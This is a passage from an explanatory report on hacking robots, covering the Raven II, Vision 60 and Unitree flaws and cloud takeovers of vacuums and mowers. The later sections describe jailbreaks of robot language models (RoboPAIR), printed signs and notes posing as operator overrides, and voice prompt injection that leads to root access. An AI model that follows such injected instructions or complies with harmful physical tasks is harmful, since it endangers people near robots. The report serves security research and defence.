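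The surgical robot's control software checked each motor command against fixed limits and then sent it to a circuit board that drove the motors. The board didn't check whether the command had changed on the way, so malicious software could alter it after the safety check. The altered commands made the robot's arms jump by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, and in a few cases the jump broke the robot's cables. Inside a patient, such a jump could tear or perforate tissue. Encrypting the surgeon's commands would not have prevented the attack, because the malicious software acted after the point where the robot would have decrypted them.

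The robot's controller corrected small errors lasting 2 to 4 ms in the next cycles, so they did not move the arms out of place. Small errors had an effect only if they lasted more than 64 ms. Larger errors could do harm sooner, sometimes before the robot's safety checks responded.

Alemzadeh and colleagues built a detector that works out what a command would do before the motors receive it. It contains a mathematical model of the arm, including the mass of each part and the behaviour of the motors. Every millisecond, it takes the positions $q_k$ and speeds $\dot{q}_k$ of the joints, together with the motor command $\tau_k$ that is about to go out, and estimates the speeds one step later:

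$$\dot{q}_{k+1} \approx \dot{q}_k + \Delta t \; a(q_k, \dot{q}_k, \tau_k)$$

Here $a$ is the acceleration the model predicts, and $\Delta t$ is 1 ms. The calculation takes about 0.011 ms, or roughly 1 per cent of the time available in each cycle.

The detector then checks whether the predicted movement is dangerous. Surgeons advised the team that a jump of more than 1 mm within 1 to 2 ms was unsafe, which corresponds to a speed of 0.5 to 1 m/s. The detector raises an alarm only if motor speed, motor acceleration and joint speed all exceed their limits, which reduces false alarms. The team set these limits by running the model 600 times without faults and recording how fast the motors and joints normally moved. After an alarm, the robot can hold its last safe position or stop.

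The team tested the detector in more than 3,000 simulated runs, some with false surgeon's inputs and others with false motor commands.

| False command | Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's input | Physics model | 89.8% | 12.4% | 88.0% |
| Surgeon's input | Robot's own checks | 53.3% | 7.7% | 84.6% |
| Motor command | Physics model | 99.8% | 11.8% | 92.0% |
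| Motor command | Robot's own checks | 81.0% | 4.6% | 90.7% |

The model's average accuracy is 90 per cent, only slightly better than the 88 per cent of the robot's existing checks. The main improvement is that it detects more attacks, and does so before the arm moves. It also raises more false alarms. If the same rate applied to real surgery, 1,000 operations without an attack would produce about 120 alarms, and stopping a robot halfway through an operation is itself risky.

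To save time, the detector models only the three joints that position the instrument and leaves out the other four, including the one that opens and closes the gripper. It would probably miss a false gripper command, even though one such command was enough to disrupt the task in the Washington experiments. It also can't recognise a smooth, slow movement in the wrong place, because a false command to cut 5 mm to the left at an ordinary speed breaks no physical limit.

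The detector works without identifying who sent a command, so it can catch a dangerous movement caused by an intruder, a faulty program or a careless operator. For the same reason, an alarm isn't evidence of an attack. Alemzadeh and colleagues note that accidental faults in surgical robots have caused similar sudden movements and injuries. They recommend running the detector on separate, trusted hardware close to the motors, since an intruder who controls the main computer could otherwise tamper with the detector.

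### The Vision 60 robot dog

The Raven II, which lacked authentication, was a laboratory prototype, but soldiers and police already use the Vision 60, made by Ghost Robotics of Philadelphia. It weighs 105 pounds (48 kg) and costs around $160,000, according to Steinberg (2026), in *Philly's Robot Dogs Are Here. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*. Operators steer it from a safe distance using its video and other sensors. In August 2025, Pennsylvania police drove one around a house where an armed suspect was holding out and rammed the back door with it, which distracted the suspect while officers went in. An attacker who had taken control of the robot or its video feed could have put those officers in danger.

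Two months later, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published the first of two advisories about the robot. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) describes three flaws in version 0.27.2. The most serious, rated 9.2 out of 10, was that the robot's unencrypted, MAVLink-based control channel didn't require authentication. An intruder could pose as the operator's tablet and take full control of the robot. Because the Vision 60 can connect over the mobile phone network as well as Wi-Fi, the intruder might not have to be nearby.

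The other two flaws could let attackers into the robot's internal network. The robot's physical ports accepted any device plugged into them, and the operator's app contained login details for the robot's Wi-Fi and main computer. An intruder on the network could read all the robot's data because ROS 2 was running with its security features off.

Campazas-Vega and colleagues, whose group found two of the three flaws, tested the consequences in a laboratory. They could read the traffic between the app and the robot and use its contents to repeat commands without logging in. They also changed internal settings that govern how the robot walks. When they flooded the robot's messaging system with malformed messages, control messages arrived late or not at all. The delays matter more on this legged robot than on a wheeled one, which can stand still. Sabouri points out that a legged robot is especially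 vulnerable at certain moments in each stride, so whether an interruption causes a fall may depend on when it occurs.

The second advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), appeared in July 2026 and covers version 5.5.0 of the app. It lists three more flaws:

- **No login.** Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page, watch the cameras, steer the robot and use its emergency stop.
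- **A hidden second session.** An intruder with a modified app could join while the real operator was working. They could watch the video and partly control the robot without disconnecting the operator or being noticed.
- **Locking out the operator.** An intruder on the local network could intercept and change messages, disconnect the operator, and prevent them from regaining control.

The lock-out is the most dangerous of these during a police operation, because the operator knows something is wrong but can't do anything about it over the link. The hidden session causes more trouble afterwards. The operator's screen shows a normal session while a second person may be influencing the robot, so an operator who truthfully says "I didn't do that" has nothing on the screen to support the claim. The open emergency stop repeats the Raven II's problem eleven years later, except that an intruder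 can trigger the stop directly instead of tricking the robot into stopping.

There is no publicly confirmed fix for any of the six flaws. Both advisories state that "No solution has been reported at this time." MITRE's *CVE 2026 12989*, the official vulnerability record for the missing login, labels one of its links "patch", but the link leads to INCIBE's advisory rather than an update. On 4 December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) still cited INCIBE's statement that there was no solution. Ghost Robotics may have given its customers an update without announcing it, which would not be surprising for a military supplier. But the second advisory again reports missing authentication, in what appears to be a much later version of the app, which suggests that at least one update had failed to solve the underlying problem.

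INCIBE lists no known exploitation of the flaws. Campazas-Vega and colleagues recommend turning on ROS 2's security features, protecting the web traffic with TLS, restricting which programs can connect, and removing the login details from the app. The manufacturer would have to make most of these changes. In the meantime, an owner can block strangers from the robot's Wi-Fi and ports, but can't add a login to the manufacturer's software.

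Security flaws in robots are often fixed slowly or not at all. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports on a public database of security flaws that the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched in December 2026. Of its 255 records specific to robots, 167 describe flaws that an intruder could exploit over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything. Only 127 of the 255, or about half, had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90 per cent of the records for AI software.

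## Takeover through setup interfaces, cloud accounts and fleets

An intruder can bypass the link between operator and robot by getting into a computer at one end of it. Intruders can sometimes reach the robot's own computer through the interface that connects a new robot to Wi-Fi. They can also break into the maker's cloud service, which may be able to send commands to every robot the maker has sold. False commands sent from either computer look genuine to the rest of the system. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target login details, cloud services and update channels.

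Signing every command on the link doesn't prevent this, because the program that checks the signatures runs on the robot's main computer. An intruder with root access can switch that program off, or leave it running and send movement commands straight to the balance controller.

Similarly, if the worker's headset and the robot each have their own protected connection to the cloud, the robot can confirm only that a command came from the cloud. Anyone who can make the cloud send a command also gets a valid tag for it. If the headset signed commands itself, the cloud couldn't forge them, but the cloud often also delivers the robot's software updates, including updates to the program that checks signatures.

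Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* describes an attack on a Unitree humanoid by Qu Shipei, of the security firm Darknavy, in front of a reporter. After about a minute, a light on the robot's head turned from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. The attack gains remote access, then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors.

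### The G1 and its telemetry

Much of the public evidence about humanoids concerns Unitree, partly because researchers can afford its robots. The company has shipped more than 37,000 robot dogs and humanoids, according to the investment firm Activant Capital.

In September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches published an assessment of Unitree's G1 humanoid. Within five seconds of starting, the robot connected to servers in China, and it sent them a status report every 300 seconds. The reports covered battery charge, joint positions, motor temperatures and running programs. Mayoral-Vilches found no notice to the owner and no way to opt out. The robot's software-update program also receives commands over one of these connections, so the connections are part of the command channel as well as a privacy problem.

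The assessment calls the robot a Trojan horse for espionage and lists audio and video among the data it transmits. The evidence for that is weaker. The messages that Mayoral-Vilches captured contained the robot's condition, while the audio and video streaming was a capability of the software. In ten minutes, the robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server, which works out at

$$\frac{187{,}378 \times 8\ \text{bits}}{600\ \text{s}} \approx 2{,}500\ \text{bits per second.}$$

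The byte count implies a data rate far too low for live video and lower than an ordinary phone call needs. The assessment also gives a rate of 1.03 million bits per second for the same connection, about 400 times as high. The higher figure may be the speed of short bursts.

The findings about credentials matter more for control. The private key that identified the robot to Unitree's cloud was in a file that any program on the robot could read, and the assessment lists login credentials that were the same on all devices. An AI agent that Mayoral-Vilches ran on the robot found these weaknesses and planned an attack on the cloud, but didn't tamper with anything. Unitree's server refused a connection without credentials, and the assessment doesn't report a successful login with the extracted ones, so it shows only that one robot might give access to the maker's cloud.

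Mayoral-Vilches still gave the G1 a B+ for security and called its design probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot to date. One layer of encryption, tied to each robot's hardware, withstood more than 500 attempts to undo it. The grade seems generous, though, because the assessment credits the robot with having no built-in secrets but also reports an encryption key that was identical on every G1.

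### UniPwn

The day after that assessment's date, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw they called UniPwn. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) called it, to the magazine's knowledge, the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw, and publishing one doesn't mean a criminal has used it.

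The flaw was in the setup interface. A new robot isn't yet on the owner's Wi-Fi, so the owner's phone sends it the network's name and password over Bluetooth. Unitree encrypted these messages with keys built into every robot, but Makris had published the keys that July, so anyone within Bluetooth range could pass as the owner. The robot also didn't check the name and password it received, so an intruder could hide instructions in them that the robot would run with root access. This type of flaw is known as command injection.

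A separate key for each robot would have kept strangers from logging in to the setup interface. Even if a stranger had logged in, proper checking of the text would have let them change only the Wi-Fi settings. According to the official record at NIST, the US standards institute, the same mistake affected both robot dogs and humanoids because Unitree's models all use firmware (built-in software) that descends from the same code.

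Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only restarted the robot. Makris warned that an intruder could also install a program that secretly steals data and blocks new firmware. If so, an update that fixes the flaw might not remove an intruder who already had access.

The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, but it stopped replying in July. Makris said that police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Unitree robot dog, ignored the researchers' attempts to warn them. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth, but said that an owner has to hack the robot to secure it properly.

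Command injection also affects other manufacturers' robots besides Unitree's, and other kinds besides humanoids. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* reports a similar flaw in the software of Universal Robots, whose arms work beside people in factories. The flaw is rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and an intruder on the factory's network could exploit it without logging in if a particular remote-control service was on. Universal Robots has released a patch.

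### The Go2 flaws

In October 2025, Olivier Laflamme and a fellow researcher bought a Unitree Go2 robot dog and found two more flaws within a week. Laflamme (2026) published the details in February in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*. Both flaws concerned the program on the robot that runs custom routines, such as a sequence of movements the owner has put together in the phone app.

The first was that the program accepted routines sent as DDS messages, the kind that ROS 2 normally uses, without authenticating the sender. A routine could contain any code, and the robot ran it with root access. Unitree had already hidden these messages in a newer version of the standard Go2, but the researchers found that they could instead alter the routines stored in the owner's phone app, and the robot would run the altered code. This attack is harder to carry out on a stranger's robot because it requires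 access to the app's stored data.

In both demonstrations, the intruder's code ran when somebody pressed a button on the robot's handheld controller, so an investigator could easily blame the wrong person. Suppose the care home's worker has a button that makes the robot offer a cup, and an intruder changes the routine behind it. The worker's command is still authentic, unaltered, current and authorised, but it now makes the robot hit the resident. A record of button presses would correctly show that the worker pressed the button just before this happened. Only a record of the routine itself, such as a digital fingerprint taken each time it runs, would show that somebody had changed it.

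Unitree handled these reports much better than it had handled UniPwn. It replied within a day, reproduced both attacks, and opened a formal channel for reporting flaws in November 2025. However, the researchers had given Unitree a private link to their technical report, and a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted the link on X before the flaws were fixed. Laflamme considered the post an honest mistake but said the link should never have left Unitree.

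### UniBLEed

On 27 August 2026, Laflamme disclosed two ways of gaining root access to the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid for developers and universities. Either would give an intruder control of the computer that runs the robot's motors, cameras and speaker. Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a report in the Russian security magazine Xakep.

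The first attack starts on the robot's local network. The robot's chatbot accepted uploaded documents without properly checking their file names, so an intruder could place a file among the scripts that another program runs as root. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) gives this flaw a severity score of 8.7.

The second starts over Bluetooth and has a score of 7.7 in VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes its most instructive part, an authorisation failure in Unitree's cloud. The robot would give its encrypted secret key to any nearby device that asked, and only Unitree's cloud could decrypt it. The cloud should have decrypted the key only for the robot's owner, but it checked only that the requester had an account, which anyone could open for free, and not that the account was linked to that robot.

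A stranger with the key could use the Bluetooth setup commands to make the robot join the stranger's own Wi-Fi network. They could then exploit an error in how the setup software handled memory to gain root access. Laflamme's list of possible consequences included spying through the cameras and microphones and switching off collision detection on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg).

VulnCheck's description of the attack as needing no pairing or credentials applies only to the first contact. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) points out that the later setup commands required the robot's key. In July 2026, Unitree made its cloud check who owns a robot before decrypting the key, so an intruder now needs either an account linked to the robot or a key obtained before the change, which might still work. A care home would therefore have to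 unlink the accounts of former staff.

Laflamme praised Unitree's response, which included $5,000 in rewards by August and $6,700 in all, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

### How far a robot worm could spread

Researchers described both UniPwn and UniBLEed as wormable, meaning that a program exploiting them could copy itself from one robot to the next without help from a person. An infected robot would search for other vulnerable robots within Bluetooth range and attack them in the same way.

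The researchers who found UniPwn said this was possible, but their published demonstration only restarted a robot. Laflamme tested it with UniBLEed on two G1 robots in one room. The Hacker News reports that the new check in Unitree's cloud blocks that exact sequence.

Two robots show that an infection can pass from one to another, but not whether an outbreak would grow. That depends on how many robots each infected one goes on to infect, which a simple model expresses as

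$$R = n \times p.$$

Here $n$ is the average number of vulnerable robots that an infected one meets before somebody cleans it, and $p$ is the chance that an attack on any one of them succeeds. If a robot in a crowded laboratory meets four others and half the attacks succeed, $R$ is 2, and the number of new infections doubles each round until the worm runs out of robots. If $R$ is below 1, the outbreak dies out. In a care home with one humanoid, the worm cannot spread unless a visitor or repair company brings in another robot. Laflamme's test shows that $p$ is above zero, but the test is too small to estimate $p$, and $n$ depends on where people keep their robots.

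### Which Unitree flaws are fixed

| Flaws | Robots and firmware | What an intruder needed | State of the fix in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | Go2 and B2 robot dogs, G1 and H1 humanoids | Bluetooth range | Unitree said in September 2025 that most fixes were complete |
| Go2, routines accepted without login | 1.1.7 to 1.1.9; also 1.1.11 on the EDU model | Access to the robot's internal messages | Closed on the standard model; likely to stay open on the EDU model |
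| Go2, routines altered in the app | 1.1.7 to 1.1.11 | Access to the app's stored data | Unitree says that 1.1.13 fixes it |
| UniBLEed | G1 EDU, 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 | Access to the local network, or Bluetooth range and the robot's key | Cloud check added in July 2026; firmware 1.5.5.0 reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack |

Much of the last column relies on the company's own statements. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version fixed UniBLEed, and on 2 September Xakep still found it unclear whether one did. In December, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that Laflamme said Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, but that he hadn't checked whether it worked.

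Older flaws also appear to remain usable. In May 2026, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) described how Benn Jordan had run commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi password. Either that robot had old firmware or Unitree had missed a similar flaw. Old firmware can also be reinstalled. When Laflamme and his colleague began work on their Go2, they loaded a version still vulnerable to UniPwn. They owned the robot, but an intruder who can load old firmware onto someone else's robot can undo a fix.

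Laflamme expects the first Go2 flaw to stay open on the EDU model, whose buyers want to send their own code to the robot. The flaw lets strangers do the same. Unitree could require a login and still let buyers send their own code, but every laboratory would then have to manage credentials. Unitree's liability depends partly on whether the law obliges a maker to fix such a flaw.

### One account, thousands of robots

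A Bluetooth attack reaches the robots in one building. A failure of authorisation in the cloud can reach robots all over the world. Before a cloud service passes on command $c$ from account $a$ to robot $r$, it should check three conditions:

$$\text{accept} = \text{valid}(a) \land \text{linked}(a, r) \land \text{permitted}(a, c)$$

Before forwarding a command, the cloud service must check that the account is genuine, that it belongs to somebody entitled to direct this robot, and that this person is allowed to give this command. Without the second check, anybody with one valid account can direct every robot on the service. Signing commands doesn't prevent this, because the cloud correctly identifies the sender and forwards the command with its own valid credentials.

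In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal was building an app to steer a DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. According to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*, he found he could control about 6,700 vacuums around the world and see their live video and floor plans. The cause was poor access control on DJI's servers. Azdoufal reported the flaw to DJI, which said it was already working on a fix. DJI released updates, but some problems remained at the time, including a way to view video without the security PIN. DJI reportedly paid him $30,000.

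Shark's vacuums had the same weakness in the certificates of individual machines. Each vacuum carried a digital certificate that identified it to the cloud, which is good practice, but the certificates' permissions were far too broad. Modern Robotics & A.I. explains that a researcher known as tokay0 could use one vacuum's certificate to send commands to others in the same cloud region. He tested this only on a second vacuum he had bought. He gained control of it, and on models with the necessary hardware he could also get the live camera picture, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

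Tokay0 then watched one region for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers. About 674,000 of the machines gave a reply associated with the command feature. That is an estimate of how many vacuums an intruder might have been able to command; nobody attacked them. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed the flaw on its servers by 20 July 2026, so owners didn't have to install anything. Centralised control exposes every robot to such a flaw, but it also lets the maker protect them all at once. Firmware flaws take longer to fix because each robot has to receive the update.

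A hacked robot vacuum can invade its owner's privacy but is too light to do much physical harm. Yarbo's robot mowers weigh more than 200 pounds (90 kg) and carry blades. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* reports that Makris, who helped discover UniPwn, gained control of every active Yarbo robot because they all had the same root password. Owners couldn't permanently change the password because each update restored the original. Yarbo first defended the access as deliberate, saying it helped the company provide support. After The Verge publicised the flaw in May 2026, Yarbo fixed some problems in its app, but SlashGear found that the most serious ones, in the firmware, remained.

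The Yarbo case also shows a limit of the common advice to put robots on a separate Wi-Fi network. One owner, a retired network architect, had done this and added his own filters, but Makris could still find his mower. A separate network protects the owner's other devices from a hijacked robot, but it doesn't stop an intruder from reaching the robot through its connection to the manufacturer, which the owner has to leave open for the remote features to work.

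### Demonstrated flaws and known crimes

Researchers or hobbyists carried out all the takeovers described so far in this section, mostly on their own robots. But strangers have maliciously hijacked household robots in at least one series of cases. Activant Capital recounts that intruders seized the cameras and controls of Ecovacs vacuums in several US cities, drove the vacuums around homes, chased pets and shouted obscenities through the speakers until the owners turned them off. There is no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw, and when the Universal Robots flaw became public, the US cybersecurity agency had received no reports of attacks using it.

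Few crimes are known, which is somewhat reassuring, but the true number is probably higher. The Ecovacs intruders wanted their victims to notice them. An intruder who only watched through the camera, or who made a humanoid stumble once, might leave the owner with only an apparent fault. An intruder with root access could also delete the logs.

The Robotic Hacking Community built a database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind both, with help from the security firm VicOne, and launched it on 2 December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November. Of the 1,134 records, 897 (79 per cent) describe flaws that an intruder can exploit over a network or from nearby. Only eight describe flaws that require someone to touch the hardware.

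The group also judged that 81 of the 255 records specific to robots could seriously affect physical safety, though it stresses that this is its own analysis rather than a count of proven attacks. It found that only about half of the 255 have a confirmed fix, but a maker may repair a flaw without publishing evidence, as may have happened with the firmware for UniBLEed. None of these percentages measures how many robots in use are vulnerable, because one record may cover a single laboratory prototype and another a whole product line. Researchers also mostly examine the robots they can buy, so Unitree's long list of flaws doesn't show that its robots are less secure than those of a rival whose products few outsiders have tested.

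Finding flaws is also becoming easier. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cybersecurity AI* that generative AI can now automate work that used to require deep knowledge of robots. They support this with tests on a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner. Several of them work in robot security and so have an interest in the conclusion. But Azdoufal, who only wanted to steer a vacuum with a game controller, also used AI.

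A published flaw proves only that an intruder could have got into the care home's robot. An investigator would need to know which firmware the robot had on the day of the fall, whether its Bluetooth was on, and which accounts could control it. The maker's cloud may hold the best record of those accounts, and an intruder who controls only the robot can't alter that record. But if the flaw was in the cloud itself, the record may show that a stranger used a valid account to send a command, which the service accepted.

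## Instructions hidden in speech, text and images

An intruder can redirect some robots with instructions on a sheet of paper, without accessing their networks, software or accounts. If a robot's AI model follows instructions in ordinary language, it may also follow those on a sign in front of the camera, from a voice near the microphone or in a document it has to read. These inputs are then part of the command channel, even though nobody designed them to carry commands.

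### How words and pictures become movement

Robots use language models in two main ways. In one, the model is a planner that turns a request into a list of steps for other software to carry out. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) describes an example, the Unitree Go2 robot dog. The robot's voice assistant turned speech into text and sent it to a language model, apparently OpenAI's GPT-3.5, along with a system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions, written by Unitree. The prompt listed 24 functions, such as walking a certain distance or taking a picture. The model replied with a short program built from these functions, and the robot ran it.

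The other way is to use a vision-language-action model, which can set movement targets without first writing a plan. A person or another program may therefore have nothing to read before the robot moves.

Either kind of model can pick up instructions from a picture. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write a model that takes both images and text as

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big)$$

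Here $I$ is the camera image and $p$ is the written instruction. The function $f_v$ turns the image into numbers, $f_t$ does the same for the text, and the language model $f_l$ combines them to produce an output $y$, such as "stop". Both sets of numbers belong to one shared space, so the model can connect the word "cup" with a picture of a cup, but words in a photograph can also influence the output much as typed words do. Software can label which part came from the operator, but the model learns from examples how much weight to give each part. The formula doesn't require the model to treat words in the picture only as information rather than as instructions.

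### Three routes to a harmful movement

In a prompt injection attack, a robot's model mistakes an outsider's words for the operator's. For example, a visitor could tape a note to a resident's chair telling the care-home robot to keep walking, and the model could treat it as an order from the remote worker. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) calls such attacks "indirect jailbreaks" because the attacker never addresses the robot directly.

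In jailbreaking proper, an authorised user such as the worker persuades the model to ignore its limits, for example by presenting a harmful task as a scene in a film. The robot may also obey a plainly harmful order from an authorised user, such as an order to knock the resident over. This involves no deception, and the robot fails because it has no effective limit.

The defences against these failures conflict. Resisting the visitor's note requires the robot to put the worker's words above all others, but resisting a jailbreak or a plainly harmful order sometimes requires it to refuse the worker. A robot that always obeyed its operator and no one else would ignore every such note, but it would also carry out any assault the operator ordered.

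### RoboPAIR

In 2024, Robey and colleagues carried out the best-known jailbreaking experiments. They tested two robots, the Go2 and a wheeled Jackal from Clearpath Robotics that used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner. They also tested Dolphins, an Nvidia driving model that wrote plans for short traffic videos but didn't control a car. The robots' tasks included blocking an emergency exit, entering a forbidden zone, hitting a person and finding the most harmful place for a bomb. The researchers tried seven tasks on each system, five times per task.

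| How the researchers asked | Go2 | Jackal | Dolphins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful order | 3 of 35 | 1 of 35 | 5 of 35 |
| Same request with fewer details, after a refusal | 34 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Order inside a fixed, hand-written template | 31 of 35 | 30 of 35 | 33 of 35 |
| PAIR, an automated method for chatbots | 17 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 9 of 35 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

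RoboPAIR automates the search for a jailbreak. One language model writes a request, and the robot's model answers it. A second language model scores how harmful the answer is, and a third scores whether the robot could carry it out. The first model then uses the scores to try again, up to ten times. The third model's check explains much of the improvement over PAIR, which often produced stories, tutorials or calls to functions that the robot didn't have. For the Go2, the researchers ran this search on a copy of the robot's setup and then read the finished requests aloud to the real robot.

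The 100 per cent success rate is less dramatic than it sounds, because it counts the best request from up to ten rounds and the robot only had to make the requested movements to succeed. In the bomb task, the Go2 walked forward a metre and sat down, with no bomb on its back. The collision task was more worrying because one of the Go2's functions switched off obstacle avoidance. After a jailbreak that used this function, the robot would walk into anything in its path.

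The second row of the table may matter more than RoboPAIR's perfect score. When the Go2 refused an order that mentioned a bomb, the researchers asked for the same movements without mentioning it, and the robot nearly always complied. This attack needs no clever program. Robey and colleagues conclude that such robots lack robust limits even when nobody is attacking them, because the harm depends on the surroundings. A chatbot can often recognise a request for bomb-making instructions from the words alone, but nobody can tell from the order "walk forward one metre" whether the corridor is empty or a frail resident is standing there.

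Plainly harmful orders usually failed. Even without a trick, however, Dolphins planned to drive through a stop sign in all five attempts, though it refused the other six tasks every time. The Go2 obeyed two of five direct requests for covert surveillance. These models are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how a robot on sale in late 2026 would behave.

### Signs that redirect robots

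Burbano and colleagues tested whether an outsider could get similar results with a printed sign. They placed a small robotic vehicle behind another that blocked its way, so the right decision was to stop. They photographed the scene from the first vehicle's camera in varying light and positions, and recorded what each model decided. Without a sign, GPT-4o chose to proceed about 4 per cent of the time. With a sign telling it to proceed, it did so 88 per cent of the time when the sign was on the blocking vehicle and 92.5 per cent when it was off to one side. For InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 17 per cent without a sign to 54 per cent with the sign on the vehicle and 42 per cent with it to the side.

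GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, but treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to move. Better vision alone would therefore not have prevented the error. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable than InternVL in some tests because it was better at reading.

Not every sign works, so the researchers used a program to search for effective wording and colours. This required repeated access to the same model and knowledge of the robot's task. In one test, a drone had to choose a roof for an emergency landing. Well-chosen words misled GPT-4o in 25.5 per cent of the images when the sign's colours were plain, and in about 73 per cent when they were optimised. In a flight simulator, where the drone could change its view as it approached, it always chose the clear roof when there was no sign. A sign on the debris-covered roof diverted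 it there in 92 per cent of runs.

Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on a driving model, so people nearby might not understand the instructions on a sign. An attacker could also show the message on a screen and clear it afterwards, which might leave the robot's saved images as the only evidence.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tried simpler notes that needed no search program. They put one of 20 printed notes on the table, photographed the scene from above and asked three models to plan how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. The arm itself did not move. Across 1,800 attempts on each model, the notes succeeded 27.0 per cent of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. A note wishing the reader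 a nice day never changed the result.

These averages understate the danger because they include notes that an attacker would soon abandon. Five notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes written to look like messages from the system, the operator or a safety procedure worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57 to 80 per cent of attempts, depending on how the researchers worded the real command. The most effective note, written as an override from the operator, had an average success rate of 80 per cent across all three models.

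Clearer orders didn't help either. When the order stated the full sorting rule instead of just naming the right basket, the success rate of attacks on Gemini rose from 21 to 41 per cent. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest this is because an explicit rule gives a note something to overwrite.

In 99.9 per cent of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues call this conscious compliance, which goes too far, because a model's explanation need not reflect how it reached its decision. Saved explanations would still be useful to an investigator, because they would often record the words that had redirected the robot.

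They also argue that Qwen resisted mainly by paying less attention to text, and that it always complied when it mentioned a note. The second claim is inconsistent with their own figures. Qwen explicitly rejected the note in 20.2 per cent of the roughly 1,710 attacks that failed against it, or about 345 times, while 90 attacks succeeded. Qwen may still be vulnerable to larger or brighter signs, but it was also better than the other two at rejecting the notes it mentioned.

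A demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 came closer than either set of experiments to measuring attacks on a robot walking among people. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a team called BT6 changed the behaviour of a Unitree Go2 using only its camera and microphone. The robot ran on two versions of Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model for robots. Speech near the microphone made it behave more aggressively, and a QR code carried an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up and jump. The demonstration shows that newer models built for robots remain vulnerable, but the report gives no success rates.

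There is less evidence about vision-language-action models. Samarakoon and colleagues cite Jones and colleagues (2025), who adapted chatbot jailbreaks to take complete control of robots run by such models. These models produce movements rather than sentences, so a filter that checks their output for harmful words can't detect an attack.

### The GEEKCon demonstration

In 2025, attackers used a spoken command to take over a robot at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that they could gain full control through voice commands or wireless links, and that compromised robots spread the attack to others. GEEKCon's honour roll lists a special award for Shipei Qu and Zikai Xu, who hijacked robots remotely through several previously unknown flaws, but it doesn't mention voice commands. Both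 worked for Darknavy, which founded the competition, so the award isn't independent confirmation of their work.

The team described the voice attack in more detail that December, at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu explains that a single spoken or typed sentence could jailbreak a Unitree humanoid's language model and lead to root access. According to heise's *39C3*, the robot was a G1, which used the language model behind ChatGPT to turn voice commands into actions. The right sentences made the model issue system commands, which the robot ran as root. Neither account mentions GEEKCon, but the researchers, the maker and the method match, so this is probably the attack shown in Shanghai.

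Qu calls the attack a jailbreak and heise calls it prompt injection. Both terms can apply, because the spoken sentence pushes the model past its limits and comes from a stranger who isn't entitled to direct the robot. The attack also resembles the command injection behind UniPwn, because in both cases text that should only have told the robot what its owner wanted could run as a program.

An attacker with root access can do far more damage than a single bad movement would. Qu adds that an attacker who also exploited a flaw in the cloud service could reach any Unitree robot connected to the internet, without needing to be within earshot.

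Unitree could have limited the damage without making the model harder to jailbreak. A voice assistant needs to make the robot walk or wave, but it doesn't need to run system commands. If the software between the model and the robot accepts only a short list of functions, a jailbreak can misuse only those functions.

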